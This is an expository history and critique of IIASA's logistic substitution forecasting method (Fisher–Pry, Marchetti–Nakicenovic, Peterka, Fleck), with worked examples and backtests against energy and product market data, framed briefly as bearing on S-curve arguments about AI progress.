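# Logistic substitution forecasting at IIASA: the method, its track record, and what it implies for S-curve arguments about AI

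## The IIASA group and the logistic curve

Logistic substitution forecasting is a way of predicting how new technologies replace old ones. The forecaster fits an S-shaped curve (the logistic curve) to each technology's past market shares and extends the curve into the future. In the 1970s a small group at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, used the method to forecast which fuels the world would burn half a century later. The group and its followers later applied it to transport networks and economic cycles.

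Some people argue that AI progress must soon level off because technological growth follows an S-curve. Most of the fifty years that the IIASA group forecast with such curves have passed, so anyone can check the forecasts against what happened.

### The institute and its energy program

According to IIASA's own history, representatives of the United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries signed its charter in London in October 1972, during the Cold War, and the Austrian government housed it in a former Habsburg summer palace at Laxenburg. Scientists from both blocs were to work there on shared problems such as food, water and energy.

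Energy was IIASA's first big study. Its first scientist arrived in June 1973, a few months before the oil shock. Anderer, McDonald and Nakicenovic wrote in *Energy in a Finite World* (1981) that until the shock there had been no urgency to think about energy globally or far ahead. Most national studies looked ten or fifteen years into the future and assumed that imports would cover any shortfall. Wolf Häfele, who came from the Nuclear Research Center in Karlsruhe to lead the program, pointed out in *A Global and Long-Range Picture of Energy Developments* (1980) that several countries might be planning to import the same barrel of oil.

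The program chose to study the years 1980 to 2030. Anderer and colleagues gave several reasons for such a long period. Refineries and power stations last 25 to 30 years, so fifty years covers two generations of equipment, as well as two generations of people and their habits. World population would roughly double, from four billion in 1975 to eight billion. New fuels also spread slowly. In the United States, a new energy source had needed fifty to sixty years to go from 3% to 50% of the market. That last figure came from the logistic work, so the method helped justify the fifty-year period.

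### The people

The group started from a model that J. C. Fisher and R. H. Pry wrote up as a company report in 1970 at General Electric's research center in Schenectady, New York. The journal version, Fisher and Pry (1971), *A simple substitution model of technological change*, showed that one simple formula closely fitted many kinds of technological replacement. Pry later became director of IIASA.

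Cesare Marchetti, an Italian physicist, arrived at IIASA in January 1974 from the Euratom research center at Ispra. He guessed that fuels compete for a market "like different brands of soap", as he wrote in *Primary Energy Substitution Models* (1975). If so, Fisher and Pry's formula might work for wood, coal, oil and gas. Nebojsa Nakicenovic, a Yugoslav who had come from Princeton, was already there as the program's first research assistant. In IIASA's *In Memory of Cesare Marchetti 1927-2023* (2023), Nakicenovic remembered gathering the historical statistics as "almost a detective activity", while Marchetti sketched the rise and fall of each fuel on logarithmic graph paper. After many tries they had rules they could program into a computer.

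Vaclav Peterka, from Prague, Franz Fleck, from Karlsruhe, and Arnulf Grübler, from the Technical University in Vienna, joined in 1976. Peterka and Fleck worked on why market shares should follow logistic curves. Fleck pictured a technology spreading through many small, unconnected decisions, much as flu spreads through chance contacts. Peterka reasoned that an industry has to earn profits to expand, so differences in profit drive differences in growth. Marchetti, Nakicenovic and colleagues (1978) summarized both theories in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, a report to the Volkswagen Foundation, which had paid for the work. Grübler later applied the method to transport.

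In *Toward a New Energy History*, the historians Gross and Needham (2026) call the IIASA group's graph of the world's fuels rising and falling in turn one of the most iconic pictures in their field. They found that graphs with very similar assumptions informed energy policy across the industrialized countries in the 1970s.

### The logistic curve

The curve is the solution of a short differential equation:

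dQ/dt = kQ(1 − Q/L)

Q is the quantity that grows and t is time, so the left side is the speed of growth. L is the ceiling that Q approaches. The constant k is Q's proportional growth rate while Q is still tiny compared with L. At that stage the bracket is close to 1, and Q grows almost exponentially. As Q nears L, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows towards zero with it. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where Q = L/2.

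Solving the equation gives

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the inflection point. So three numbers fix the whole curve: L for how high it goes, k for how steep it is, and t₀ for when it happens. The table follows one such curve with a ceiling of 100, a k of 0.1 per year and an inflection point in year 40. For comparison it also has an exponential curve that starts at the same level and never slows down.

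| Year | Q | Added per year | Growth rate per year | Log-odds of Q/L | Exponential with the same start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 9.8% | −4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 11.9 | 1.05 | 8.8% | −2 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 50.0 | 2.50 | 5.0% | 0 | 98.2 |
| 60 | 88.1 | 1.05 | 1.2% | +2 | 726 |
| 80 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 0.2% | +4 | 5,362 |

"Growth is slowing" can mean two things here. The percentage growth rate falls from the first year, but the amount added each year rises until year 40, halfway up the curve.

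The last column allows a comparison with exponential growth. After twenty years the logistic curve is at 11.9 and the exponential at 13.3, a gap that noisy historical data could easily hide. Twenty years later the exponential is almost twice as high as the logistic.

### Log-odds

It is hard to judge by eye whether scattered points lie on an S-shaped curve. It is much easier to see whether they lie on a straight line, and a small piece of algebra turns the one into the other. Write f for Q/L, the fraction of the ceiling that Q has reached. Then f/(1 − f) is the ratio of what Q has covered to what remains. Gamblers call such a ratio the odds. Putting the solution above into this ratio leaves e^(k(t − t₀)), and taking the natural logarithm leaves

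ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

The left side is the log-odds. If f follows a logistic curve, its log-odds plotted against time form a straight line with slope k that crosses zero at the inflection point. In the table, the log-odds rise by 2 every twenty years, so k is 0.1 per year. Two points are enough to draw the line, and a ruler can extend it to any date. Grübler recalled in the IIASA tribute that Marchetti did this by hand for his whole career.

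The slope k also determines how long substitution takes. The log-odds are about −4.6 at a 1% share and zero at 50%, so a new source needs 4.6/k years to get from 1% to half the market. The IIASA reports call this period the time constant. The takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is nearly the same length, 4.4/k. Häfele estimated that a new energy source needs about 60 years to reach half the market in the United States and 100 years worldwide. The world figure implies a k of about 0.046, so a fuel's share would grow by less than 5% a year while it was tiny.

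But log-odds plots distort changes in market share. Going from 1% to 2% of a market moves the plotted point up by 0.7, while going from 50% to 51% moves it by only 0.04. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in a later report also titled *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, warned that the top and bottom of their graphs were very sensitive for this reason. Errors near the middle are easier to miss. There, an error of five percentage points shifts the plotted point by just 0.2, on a graph that spans more than 9 units between 1% and 99%, so a forecast can look like a near-perfect fit even when it is badly off in tons of oil.

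### Shares and amounts

People use the logistic curve to describe either a market share or an absolute amount, such as the number of people in a country or the length of its railways. No technology can have more than the whole market, so the upper limit L of a market share is 1 by definition, and the forecaster has to estimate only k and t₀. For an absolute amount, L could be almost anything, so the forecaster has to estimate it too. The log-odds plot also requires choosing L first, since f is Q divided by L. Grübler said in the same tribute that the final level of a growth process still under way is very uncertain, and that Marchetti used to pick it just by looking at the data.

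The IIASA group forecast each fuel's share of total energy use. To get quantities of fuel, Marchetti multiplied the shares by a separate forecast of total use, which he assumed would grow by 2% a year for the world. A fuel's share can easily fall while the quantity burned rises. If its share drops from 50% to 30% over fifty years while total use grows by 2% a year, total use becomes 2.7 times as large, and people burn about 60% more of the fuel than they did at the start. A forecast of tons burned can therefore be badly wrong even when the share forecast is correct, if the forecast of total use is wrong.

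### From populations to hybrid corn

The first logistic curves described amounts. Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, proposed the equation in 1838 to describe the growth of human populations. The American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the 1920s and applied it widely. His work with Lowell Reed on the US population shows the risk in estimating a ceiling. Their approach described the population well up to 1930, according to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth*, but the country grew much faster in the following decades.

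The economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, applied the logistic curve to the share of corn that American farmers planted with higher-yielding hybrids instead of traditional seed. He fitted a separate curve to each state and to smaller districts, then summarized the differences between places with three numbers: when the switch began, how fast it went and where it stopped. He explained all three mainly by profit. Seed companies went first to the areas with the biggest markets, so farmers in parts of Iowa were planting a tenth of their corn with hybrids by 1936, while those in parts of Alabama took until after 1948. Farmers also switched faster where the hybrids added more bushels per acre.

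The third number, where the switch stopped, was often well below the maximum of 100%. Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid by 1959. But in the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had levelled off at somewhere between 30% and 60%, because hybrids did not pay on poor land. He added that better hybrids or a better market for corn would move these ceilings.

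In 1961 Edwin Mansfield, another economist, studied how quickly firms copied twelve innovations in four industries. He concluded that firms copy faster when the innovation is more profitable and slower when it needs a larger investment.

Fisher and Pry dropped most of this. Their formula left out profits and required no estimate of a ceiling, since they assumed that a new technology with a few percent of the market would go on to take all of it. Marchetti and his colleagues at IIASA chose the formula because it was the "most phenomenological" version available, by which they meant that it described the data without explaining the causes.

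### Looking for laws

Marchetti and Nakicenovic wanted little theory because they thought economic models with many linked equations worked only for short and perhaps medium-range forecasts. Over fifty years, they argued, the numbers in the equations change, and the equations themselves may change too. They proposed to ignore the details, as physicists do, and look for "long-term invariants", regularities that persist while other things change. Häfele, by contrast, held that nobody could predict fifty years ahead, and the main energy study offered scenarios with high and low demand instead.

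When colleagues told Marchetti that he should explain the curves before using them, he refused. He replied that laws either work or don't, and that the only reason to accept one is that it passes every test. His example was thermodynamics, which holds whatever one believes about the motion of molecules. That is a fair point about physics, where experimenters can repeat a test as often as they like, but the world has replaced its fuels only once. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had about 300 examples with consistently good fits, but these were not 300 separate tests, because they came from 60 sets of data on 30 regions and subsystems, and a number of the regions overlapped. The regions included the world, the industrialized countries of Europe as a group, and France, Italy and Britain individually.

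## The Fisher–Pry model of one technology replacing another

Fisher and Pry thought of technical progress mostly as substitution. A new product usually meets a need that people already have, so it grows at the expense of an older one. A household that starts buying detergent buys less soap. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, went further and suggested viewing all of society's material development as a series of such replacements in food, clothing, shelter, transport and a few other basic needs.

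Besides assuming that a newcomer with a few percent of its market will go on to take all of it, Fisher and Pry assumed that the percentage growth of its share is proportional to the share the old technology still holds. With f for the new technology's market share, that is

(1/f) · df/dt = k(1 − f)

The new technology's share, f, grows at a relative rate of 0.95k a year when it is 5%, 0.5k when it is 50%, and 0.1k when it is 90%. The model is the logistic equation with the ceiling fixed at 1.

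### The straight line and the takeover time

Because f follows a logistic curve, its log-odds rise by k every year. The ratio f/(1 − f) is the ratio of new sales to old sales, so k is the difference between the growth rates of the two products. If detergent sales grow by 20% a year while soap sales shrink by 10%, k is about 0.3. Using the model therefore means assuming that this difference stays constant from the first few percent of the market to the last.

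Fisher and Pry described each substitution by its takeover time, the time the new technology takes to go from a 10% share to a 90% share. Over that period, the odds (the new technology's share divided by the old one's) rise from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. Since the odds grow exponentially at rate k, the takeover time is ln(81)/k, or about 4.4/k.

Suppose a new product has 5% of a market in year 0 and 10% in year 5. Its log-odds rise from −2.944 to −2.197, an increase of 0.747 in five years, so k is about 0.149 a year. The product reaches half the market, where the log-odds are zero, near year 20. It reaches 90% near year 34, so the takeover time, from 10% to 90%, is about 29 years.

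Two early measurements are a weak basis for a forecast. If the share in year 5 was 9%, the product reaches 90% in year 41, but if it was 11%, the product gets there in year 30. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (2026) warns that people are especially prone to overconfident curve fitting when a technology is still in its formative phase.

### The seventeen cases

Fisher and Pry fitted their line to seventeen substitutions. Peterka reprinted each substitution's takeover time and the year its line crosses 50%. The last column of the table gives the year each line reaches 90%, calculated from those two numbers.

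| New technology / old technology | Takeover time (years) | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic / natural rubber | 58 | 1956 | 1985 |
| Synthetic / natural fibers | 58 | 1969 | 1998 |
| Plastic / natural leather | 57 | 1957 | 1986 |
| Margarine / butter | 56 | 1957 | 1985 |
| Electric arc / open-hearth specialty steels | 47 | 1947 | 1971 |
| Water-based / oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 | 1989 |
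| Open-hearth / Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 | 1928 |
| Sulfate / tree-tapped turpentine | 42 | 1959 | 1980 |
| Titanium / lead and zinc paint pigments | 26 | 1949 | 1962 |
| Plastic / hardwood floors in homes | 25 | 1966 | 1979 |
| Plastic / other pleasure-boat hulls | 20 | 1966 | 1976 |
| Organic / inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 | 1956 |
| Synthetic / natural tire fibers | 17.5 | 1948 | 1957 |
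| Plastic / metal cars | 16 | 1981 | 1989 |
| Basic oxygen / open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 | 1973 |
| Detergent / soap (US) | 8.75 | 1951 | 1955 |
| Detergent / soap (Japan) | 8.25 | 1962 | 1966 |

To compare the cases on one graph, Fisher and Pry measured time from each midpoint in units of half the takeover time. On that scale the odds equal 9 raised to the power of the time for every product, so all the cases should fall on the same line. Most points lay close to it. The main exception was synthetic rubber, which got a large push during the Second World War.

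Takeover times varied sevenfold, from about 8 to 58 years. Detergent displaced soap almost as fast in Japan as it had in the United States eleven years earlier. The four slowest new technologies all competed with farm products. But synthetic fibers took 17.5 years to take over in tires and 58 years in the fiber market as a whole, so the takeover time also depends on how broadly the forecaster defines the market.

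The fit for fibers is easy to check, because Peterka and Fleck printed the market shares in their volume of IIASA's 1978 report to the Volkswagen Foundation. Synthetics had 4.4% of the market in 1930, 10% in 1940, 22% in 1950 and 43% in 1965. A line with the published takeover time and midpoint gives 5%, 10%, 19% and 42% for the same years. The largest miss is in 1960, when the line gives 34% and the actual share was 29%. The fit is good over these 35 years, but the data stop below half the market, so they contain no evidence that synthetics would take the rest.

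### How the extrapolations turned out

By 1970, six of the seventeen fitted lines had passed 90%, and a seventh was about to. Those seven cases could test the shape of the curve but could hardly test a forecast. Nine more were between 50% and 90%. Only plastic cars, at about 5%, had nearly all of the substitution ahead.

That forecast failed. The line reaches 90% in 1989, but carmakers still build car bodies mostly from steel and aluminum, though they use plenty of plastic in bumpers, dashboards and trim. The rule about a few percent of the market applied to this case and predicted the wrong outcome.

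The line for margarine reaches 97% by 2000, but the substitution reversed, and Americans now eat more butter than margarine. Synthetic rubber's line passes 99% in about 2017, but its growth in share stalled, and natural rubber still makes up nearly half of the rubber the world uses. The fiber forecast correctly predicted that synthetics would gain share but overestimated how much. Its line leaves about 2% of the market for all natural fibers by 2020, while cotton alone has about a fifth of the world market.

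The forecasts for steel and detergent did better. The open hearth furnace, which had itself displaced the Bessemer converter, has almost disappeared, and detergent has replaced soap for most laundry. But the steel forecast compared only the open hearth and the basic oxygen furnace, and electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, now make most American steel. Forecasting such a sequence requires a rule for three or more competitors.

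Older substitutions can be used to test forecasts made when the new technology's share was still small. One of two suitable data sets in the 1978 report is Edwin Mansfield's count of American locomotives. Diesels made up 1.4% of the fleet at the end of 1939 and 9.5% at the end of 1945. A Fisher–Pry line through those two points reaches half the fleet in late 1952 and 90% in mid-1959. Diesels actually reached half in 1952 and 90% in 1957. The forecast was within a year at the midpoint but about two years late at 90%, because the railroads dropped steam faster than the line implied.

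*Convex drops in technological substitutions* (Dattée, 2017) describes a more extreme version of this. In many substitutions, sales of the old product suddenly drop below the smooth decline that standard diffusion models predict. A company that relies on the smooth curve can badly misjudge how much it will still sell.

Steamships did worse in the same kind of test. Steam had 5.4% of American shipping in 1830 and 10.2% in 1840. The line through those points crosses 50% in 1872 and 90% in 1904. Steam actually reached those shares in about 1893 and 1919, roughly 21 and 15 years later than predicted.

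These cases are too few to give a success rate, and both backtests use technologies that won in the end. 

### Profits as the cause

Mansfield's work on copying suggested that profits and investment needs set the speed of a substitution. Peterka wanted to turn this into a formula, so that a forecaster could calculate k for a new technology before it had any sales history. He assumed that an established technology pays for its own growth. Producers need outside money to start, but afterwards they build new capacity out of the profits from existing capacity:

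a · dP/dt = P(p − c)

P is yearly production, p the market price, c the cost of making one unit, and a the investment needed to raise yearly production by one unit. Production therefore grows at the rate (p − c)/a. If the old and new technologies sell at the same price and need the same investment, the difference between their growth rates is

k = (c_old − c_new)/a

The price cancels out, so nobody has to forecast it. Suppose a new process saves $10 per ton, and a plant costs $100 for each ton it can make in a year. Then k is 0.1 and the takeover time is 44 years. If the process saves $20 per ton, the takeover time falls to 22 years.

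Peterka's theory predicts the slope as well as the shape, but it yields a logistic curve only if the ratio of cost advantage to investment stays constant for decades. The introduction to Peterka and Fleck's volume called this assumption a possible weak point. Peterka answered that experience lowers both production and investment costs, and that short-term fluctuations average out. He also varied the investment one technology needed from half to twice that of the other, and the log-odds plot stayed nearly straight between 10% and 90%.

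In *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution* (1979), the nuclear engineer Spinrad pointed out that in capital-intensive industries the price is above the operating cost of nearly every technology. Peterka's equation therefore makes even uneconomic technologies grow exponentially. Spinrad also thought that self-financing described centrally planned economies rather than market economies, where investors move money into and out of an industry.

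Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, worked out two alternatives for market economies. Both keep Peterka's idea that a technology expands in proportion to its existing capacity, which Spinrad took as a measure of how far investors trust it. The "cost model" measures the technology's economic appeal by the earnings left after normal interest and dividends, while the "price model" uses the price a producer would have to charge to earn the industry's usual return.

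Spinrad tried all three models on an invented electricity industry with three kinds of power station. When the industry grew fast, the kind that had the lowest costs but was fairly expensive to build lost market share in Peterka's model and gained it very rapidly in the cost model. In the price model, it gained or lost share slowly, depending on the return investors expected. All three models produce similar S-shaped curves, so a good fit to past shares cannot show which model gives the right slope. Spinrad preferred the price model but wrote that all three should be treated only as suggestions until someone had checked them against real data.

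### Imitation as the cause

Fleck started from the buyers. In his model, someone who still uses the old product switches in a given period with probability αf + β. The α term stands for imitation, which grows with the number of people who have already switched, and β for the willingness to try something new without their example. The new share then grows as

df/dt = (αf + β)(1 − f)

If β is zero, this is Fisher and Pry's equation with k equal to α. If β is small, growth peaks slightly before the halfway point. Fleck put the peak at a share of 46% for synthetic fibers and 49% for steamships.

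The model explains why growth is slow at first, when there are few people to imitate, and slow again at the end, when few are left to switch. It does not predict the slope, because Fleck had to estimate α and β from the market shares. It also treats all buyers as alike. *Dynamics of Social Factors in Technological Substitutions* (Dattée and Weil, 2005) makes a broader criticism of models that treat adoption like an epidemic. These models fit historical data well, but the fit explains little because they assume that everyone is connected to everyone else and decides by the same criteria.

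### The missing failures

Fleck acknowledged that he considered only successful innovations. In his equations, nobody who switches to a new technology ever switches back, so it cannot fail. But some new technologies do fail after a promising start. Peterka gave the example of the airship, which lost to the airplane.

One of Fleck's own cases shows how a test of the model can leave out a slowdown. He fitted his model to the spread of "modern math", a new way of teaching the subject, through American schools. The model put it in 83.5% of schools by 1962, but the actual figure was 65%. Growth slowed further in 1963. Fleck suggested that the burst of effort after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik was fading. He tested the fit only on the data up to 1962.

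This kind of selection matters most for the rule that a technology with a few percent of a market will go on to take all of it. Suppose a hundred technologies reach 5% of their markets and forty go on to take over. A historian who collects completed substitutions will find forty good logistic curves and no exceptions, although the rule failed for the other sixty technologies. A fair test would list every technology that reached 5%, including the forgotten ones, and count how many reached 90%. Of Fisher and Pry's seventeen cases, only the plastic car was still at such an early stage when they published.

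## The IIASA method for several competing technologies

Fisher and Pry's model works well for two technologies. When the new technology's share follows a logistic curve, the old one's share follows the same curve upside down, and the two always add up to 1. But in the twentieth century more than two fuels usually held important shares of the energy market at once, and three or more logistic curves do not in general add up to 1. A logistic curve also goes only up or only down, whereas coal's share of world energy rose for decades and then fell.

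Marchetti dealt with both problems in 1975. He let every fuel but one follow a logistic curve and gave the rest of the market to the oldest fuel still gaining share. He called the rule "First in - first out" because the fuel that started growing first is also the first to stop.

### The algorithm

By 1979 Marchetti and Nakicenovic had turned the rule into a procedure for a computer:

1. Order the technologies by the date they entered the market.
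2. For each technology whose share is steadily growing or declining, plot the log-odds of the share against time and fit a straight line by least squares. The line gives the technology's share in any year.
3. Find the oldest technology that is still gaining share. This is the saturating technology, and its share is 1 minus the sum of all the others.
4. Calculate the log-odds y of the saturating technology's share for each year. After the share has peaked, find the year in which y″/y′, the ratio of the curvature of y to its slope, is smallest. Saturation ends in that year.
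5. From then on, let the technology decline along a straight log-odds line with the slope y′ it had in that year. The next-oldest technology becomes the saturating one. Repeat until only the newest technology is left or the forecast period ends.

Step 4 looks for the moment when the share begins to decline logistically, which would appear as a straight line in log-odds. Just after the peak, the log-odds curve is nearly flat but bends strongly, so the ratio of curvature to slope is large. The ratio shrinks as the curve straightens, then rises again if newer technologies make it bend down more sharply. The ratio is at its minimum when the slope is changing most slowly relative to its steepness.

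Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose this rule because it matched a number of past substitutions; it does not follow from any theory. Four years earlier, in an appendix to Marchetti's paper, Nakicenovic had used a preset constant to decide when the transition was over.

### A worked example

Suppose wood has 5% of a market, coal 35%, oil 42% and gas 18%. Past data give a slope of −0.04 a year for wood, −0.03 for coal and 0.05 for gas. Oil is the oldest fuel still gaining share, so its share is whatever the other three leave. The program works year by year, but a ten-year step shows the changes more clearly.

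| Fuel | Share in year 0 | Log-odds in year 0 | Change in ten years | Log-odds in year 10 | Share in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 5% | −2.94 | −0.4 | −3.34 | 3.4% |
| Coal | 35% | −0.62 | −0.3 | −0.92 | 28.5% |
| Gas | 18% | −1.52 | +0.5 | −1.02 | 26.6% |
| Oil | 42% | | | | 41.5% (remainder) |

If oil had followed its own logistic curve, with the same slope as gas, it would have reached 54% and the four shares would have added up to 113%.

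Oil's share peaks at just over 42% around year 4, then falls because gas has started to gain more each year than wood and coal lose. The calculation uses no information about oil wells or oil prices. The ratio of curvature to slope reaches its minimum around year 58, when oil has 11% of the market and gas has 80%. From then on, oil declines along a line with a slope of −0.056 a year, and gas is the saturating technology.

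If gas grows faster, with a slope of 0.07, it has 30.7% of the market in year 10 instead of 26.6%, and all the extra 4.1 points come from oil. Wood and coal have the same shares as before, because in this method a newcomer cannot affect a technology already in decline.

In the 1979 report, Marchetti and Nakicenovic raised nuclear power's assumed share of world energy in 2000 from 6% to 10% and saw no effect on coal. They called this "very refreshing, if unexpected", given how bitterly people were arguing over coal and nuclear power. But coal was already in decline, so the algorithm guaranteed that its curve would stay the same whatever they assumed about nuclear power. For the same reason, the method cannot forecast a revival of coal.

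### Time constants

Nakicenovic (1979) published the program and its manual as *Software Package for the Logistic Substitution Model*. The program handles up to seven competitors. The user chooses which years of data to fit for each competitor and puts the competitors in order. The user can also replace a fitted line by entering two years and the competitor's share in each.

For a young technology with little data, the forecaster needs another way to estimate the slope. The group used the time constant, which is how long a technology takes to grow from 1% to 50% of a market. Marchetti and Nakicenovic put it at about 100 years for the world, which means a slope of about 0.046 a year (ln 99 divided by 100). The slopes they fitted in the 1978 version of their report are slightly steeper, at 0.049 for oil and 0.048 for gas, which correspond to 94 and 95 years.

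Smaller markets mostly changed faster. The slopes in this table follow from the time constants in the two versions of the report.

| Market | Time constant (years) | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|
| World | about 100 | 0.046 |
| Austria | about 100 | 0.046 |
| Canada | 70–80 | 0.057–0.066 |
| France | about 50 | 0.092 |
| Japan | about 40 | 0.115 |
| West Germany, oil | about 25 | 0.18 |
| West Germany, gas | about 15 | 0.31 |

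Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that each market has a fairly stable time constant, and they used this to fill in missing slopes. The two West German figures differ, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic described the one for gas as suspiciously short.

### The expected slowdown

Marchetti and Nakicenovic reasoned that a new energy source's share grows very fast at first, while the source depends on outside money, an "investment in faith", and more slowly once it has to pay its own way. They expected the change to show up as a kink in the log-odds line when the source had 2% or 3% of the market. If no kink had appeared yet, they suspected that it was still to come and that the slope so far was too steep.

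Natural gas often kept its early speed until it had about 10% of the market, possibly because it could use existing pipes. In Britain, gas went from 1% of the energy market in 1968 to 10% in 1970 by taking over the network that had carried gas made from coal. Marchetti and Nakicenovic treated 1970 as the kink and fitted their line only to the points after 1969. They saw no kink in West Germany, so they kept the fast line there but warned that it might overestimate gas. On that projection, oil would almost disappear from West Germany by 2000. They suggested that cars could then run on liquefied natural gas, hydrogen or methanol.

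The choice could change a forecast greatly. Nuclear power's share of American electricity was rising steeply in the 1970s and had not slowed. When Marchetti and Nakicenovic assumed a kink before the end of the decade, their forecast of its share in 2000 fell by more than half, to about 30%.

### Nuclear power and SOLFUS

For world energy as a whole, nuclear power's history was too short to fit because the program found only two usable years of data. In the 1978 report, Marchetti and Nakicenovic printed the slope of the line through those two points, 0.195 a year. Extending that line to 2000 would give nuclear power about two-thirds of the world's energy.

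They replaced it with an assumption based on the International Atomic Energy Agency's list of plants planned or under construction, which implied that nuclear power would have 5% to 10% of the market by 1990. To allow for delays, they chose 6% in 2000. In the manual's worked example, Nakicenovic entered nuclear power as 1% in 1970 and 6% in 2000, which gives a slope of 0.061 and a time constant of 75 years. This is somewhat faster than oil or gas, although the main report describes nuclear power's rate as equal to that of earlier fuels. The actual share in 1970 was about 0.5%, according to the program's own data.

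The last entrant in the world forecast was "SOLFUS", a hypothetical future solar or fusion source that would reach 1% of the market in 2000 and then grow as fast as nuclear power. It had little effect on the forecast for the next fifty years, because it would not noticeably affect nuclear power until about 2050. For the United States, Marchetti and Nakicenovic had SOLFUS enter in 1990. They admitted that there was "no basis whatsoever" for this, except that a new source could hardly reach 1% any sooner.

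The method needs an entrant of this kind because the newest technology never declines and, with nothing to replace it, eventually takes the whole market. Marchetti had shown this in 1975 by leaving nuclear power and all other new sources out of the American forecast. In the resulting forecast, the United States ended up running entirely on natural gas, which he called absurd. So every long forecast depends on a guess about what comes next and when.

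### How good were the fits?

Marchetti and Nakicenovic reported roughly 300 good fits, but these came from only 60 databases, so one database often produced several cases. For example, they analyzed world energy both with and without wood. France and Britain also each appear twice in the report, with figures from different sources.

Many of the national figures covered only 1960 to 1974. Over such a short period, many smooth trends look logistic. Suppose a fuel's share rises in a straight line from 20% to 34%, by one percentage point a year. A logistic curve through the two end points stays within about 0.6 percentage points of that line. A good fit to fifteen years of data is therefore weak evidence that the share follows an S-curve, and even weaker evidence of where it will go next.

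The report's good fits for both single countries and the whole world also raise a problem, because the average of several logistic curves is not usually a logistic curve. For example, two countries might have equally large energy markets. In each, a new fuel goes from 1% to 50% of the market in 25 years, but it reaches 1% in the second country fifty years later than in the first. When the fuel has 99% of the first market, it has only 1% of the second. Its combined share is then 50% and hardly changing, whereas a logistic curve is steepest at 50%. Logistic curves can still be useful approximations for both countries and the world, but they cannot describe both exactly.

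The world graph rests on only three fitted lines, for wood, oil and gas. Coal began as the saturating technology and was assigned the remaining share, while nuclear power and SOLFUS were assumptions. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that the fit to the historical data appeared perfect. Their 1978 tables allow a closer look at the last few years. The actual shares here leave out wood, for which they had no figures after 1950.

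| Fuel | Actual 1970 | Fitted 1970 | Actual 1974 | Fitted 1974 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 36.1% | 34.9% | 33.2% | 30.2% |
| Oil | 42.4% | 40.3% | 44.2% | 41.7% |
| Gas | 21.1% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 24.6% |

Gas had almost stopped gaining share, while its fitted line kept rising. By 1974 the line was more than three percentage points too high. This gap is easy to miss on the log-odds graph, where it is only about 0.18 units. Four years are too few to show that the trend had ended, but the gap matters because Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected gas to dominate the next fifty years.

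### The 1900–1920 backtest

Forecasts of data left out of the fit are better evidence. Marchetti and Nakicenovic fitted their lines only to data from 1900 to 1920, extended them over the next half-century, and found extraordinary agreement with the later data. The largest error they reported was for gas, about 7 percentage points at the end of the period, which they thought small for a fifty-year forecast that spanned a depression and a war.

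The method clearly did better than a persistence forecast, which assumes nothing changes. In the data, coal's market share fell from about 76% in 1920 to 36% in 1970, while oil's rose from 7% to 42%. A persistence forecast made in 1920 would have missed the 1970 shares by about 40 percentage points for coal and 35 for oil.

The 7-point error for gas is a third of its actual market share in 1970, which was 21%. The forecast was probably too low, because a log-odds line through the gas shares for 1900 (0.9%) and 1920 (2.0%) reaches only 15% in 1970. Marchetti and Nakicenovic also expected a kink at a share of 2%, and they acknowledged that the long-term slope for gas might not yet have settled. Someone who followed their advice in 1920 would have expected the growth of gas to slow, and would probably have made a larger error.

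Nobody could have made this forecast in 1920 with the same method, because Marchetti and Nakicenovic used the whole record to design its rules. They held back the later data when they fitted the lines, but they already knew that coal had peaked and oil had overtaken it, and they had used a few cases of this kind to work out how to handle saturation. A stricter test would have fixed the rules first and then applied them to markets that nobody in the group had looked at.

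The period was also favorable because no new source became important. Nuclear power had about 0.5% of the market in 1970, so leaving it out did no harm. Marchetti and Nakicenovic argued that newcomers would matter just as little over the next fifty years, since with a time constant of 100 years, a source that starts at 1% reaches only 9% in that time. But their argument assumes that the next newcomer will grow as slowly as oil and gas did.

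The group made two other tests of this kind. Marchetti used figures from the 1930s to forecast oil's share of American energy up to 1970 and reported errors of less than 1%. His text gives the fitting period as 1930 to 1935, but his graph gives it as 1930 to 1940. In the summary of the 1978 project, Marchetti and Nakicenovic described a test in which Peterka fitted his own equations to data for 1945 to 1971 and ran them backwards to reconstruct the earlier history of world energy. This checked whether the trends were stable, but Peterka already knew the history he was reconstructing.

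### Wars, depressions and the trend

The boldest claim in the 1979 report is that wars, depressions and price shocks do not change the long-term trend. Shares may leave their lines for a while, but they return. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". In Germany, for example, two wars, a depression and partition greatly affected how much energy Germans used but had relatively little effect on the shares of the different fuels.

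Marchetti and Nakicenovic's main American example of a disturbance comes from the Depression years, when oil rose well above its trend line and coal fell below its own. They found it striking that the old trend had resumed by 1940, after about twenty years. But they also considered twenty years of data an excellent base for a fit, and a forecaster who used the American data from those twenty years would have fitted the disturbance instead of the long-term trend.

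Marchetti and Nakicenovic were unsure what had caused the shift in market share from coal to oil. In 1978 they described a sudden drop in coal production and suggested looking into how the coal industry was organized. A year later they described a sudden rise in oil production and suggested the spread of the automobile as a possible cause. Market shares alone cannot settle the question, because a drop in coal production and a rise in oil production both lower coal's share and raise oil's.

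The French curves have a twist at the Second World War and do not simply return to the earlier trend. Marchetti and Nakicenovic could make everything fit by assuming that the energy system had hibernated under German occupation and deleting those five years. That may be a reasonable description, but it means that the war delayed the whole substitution by five years, so the dates in a forecast from before the war would have stayed five years too early.

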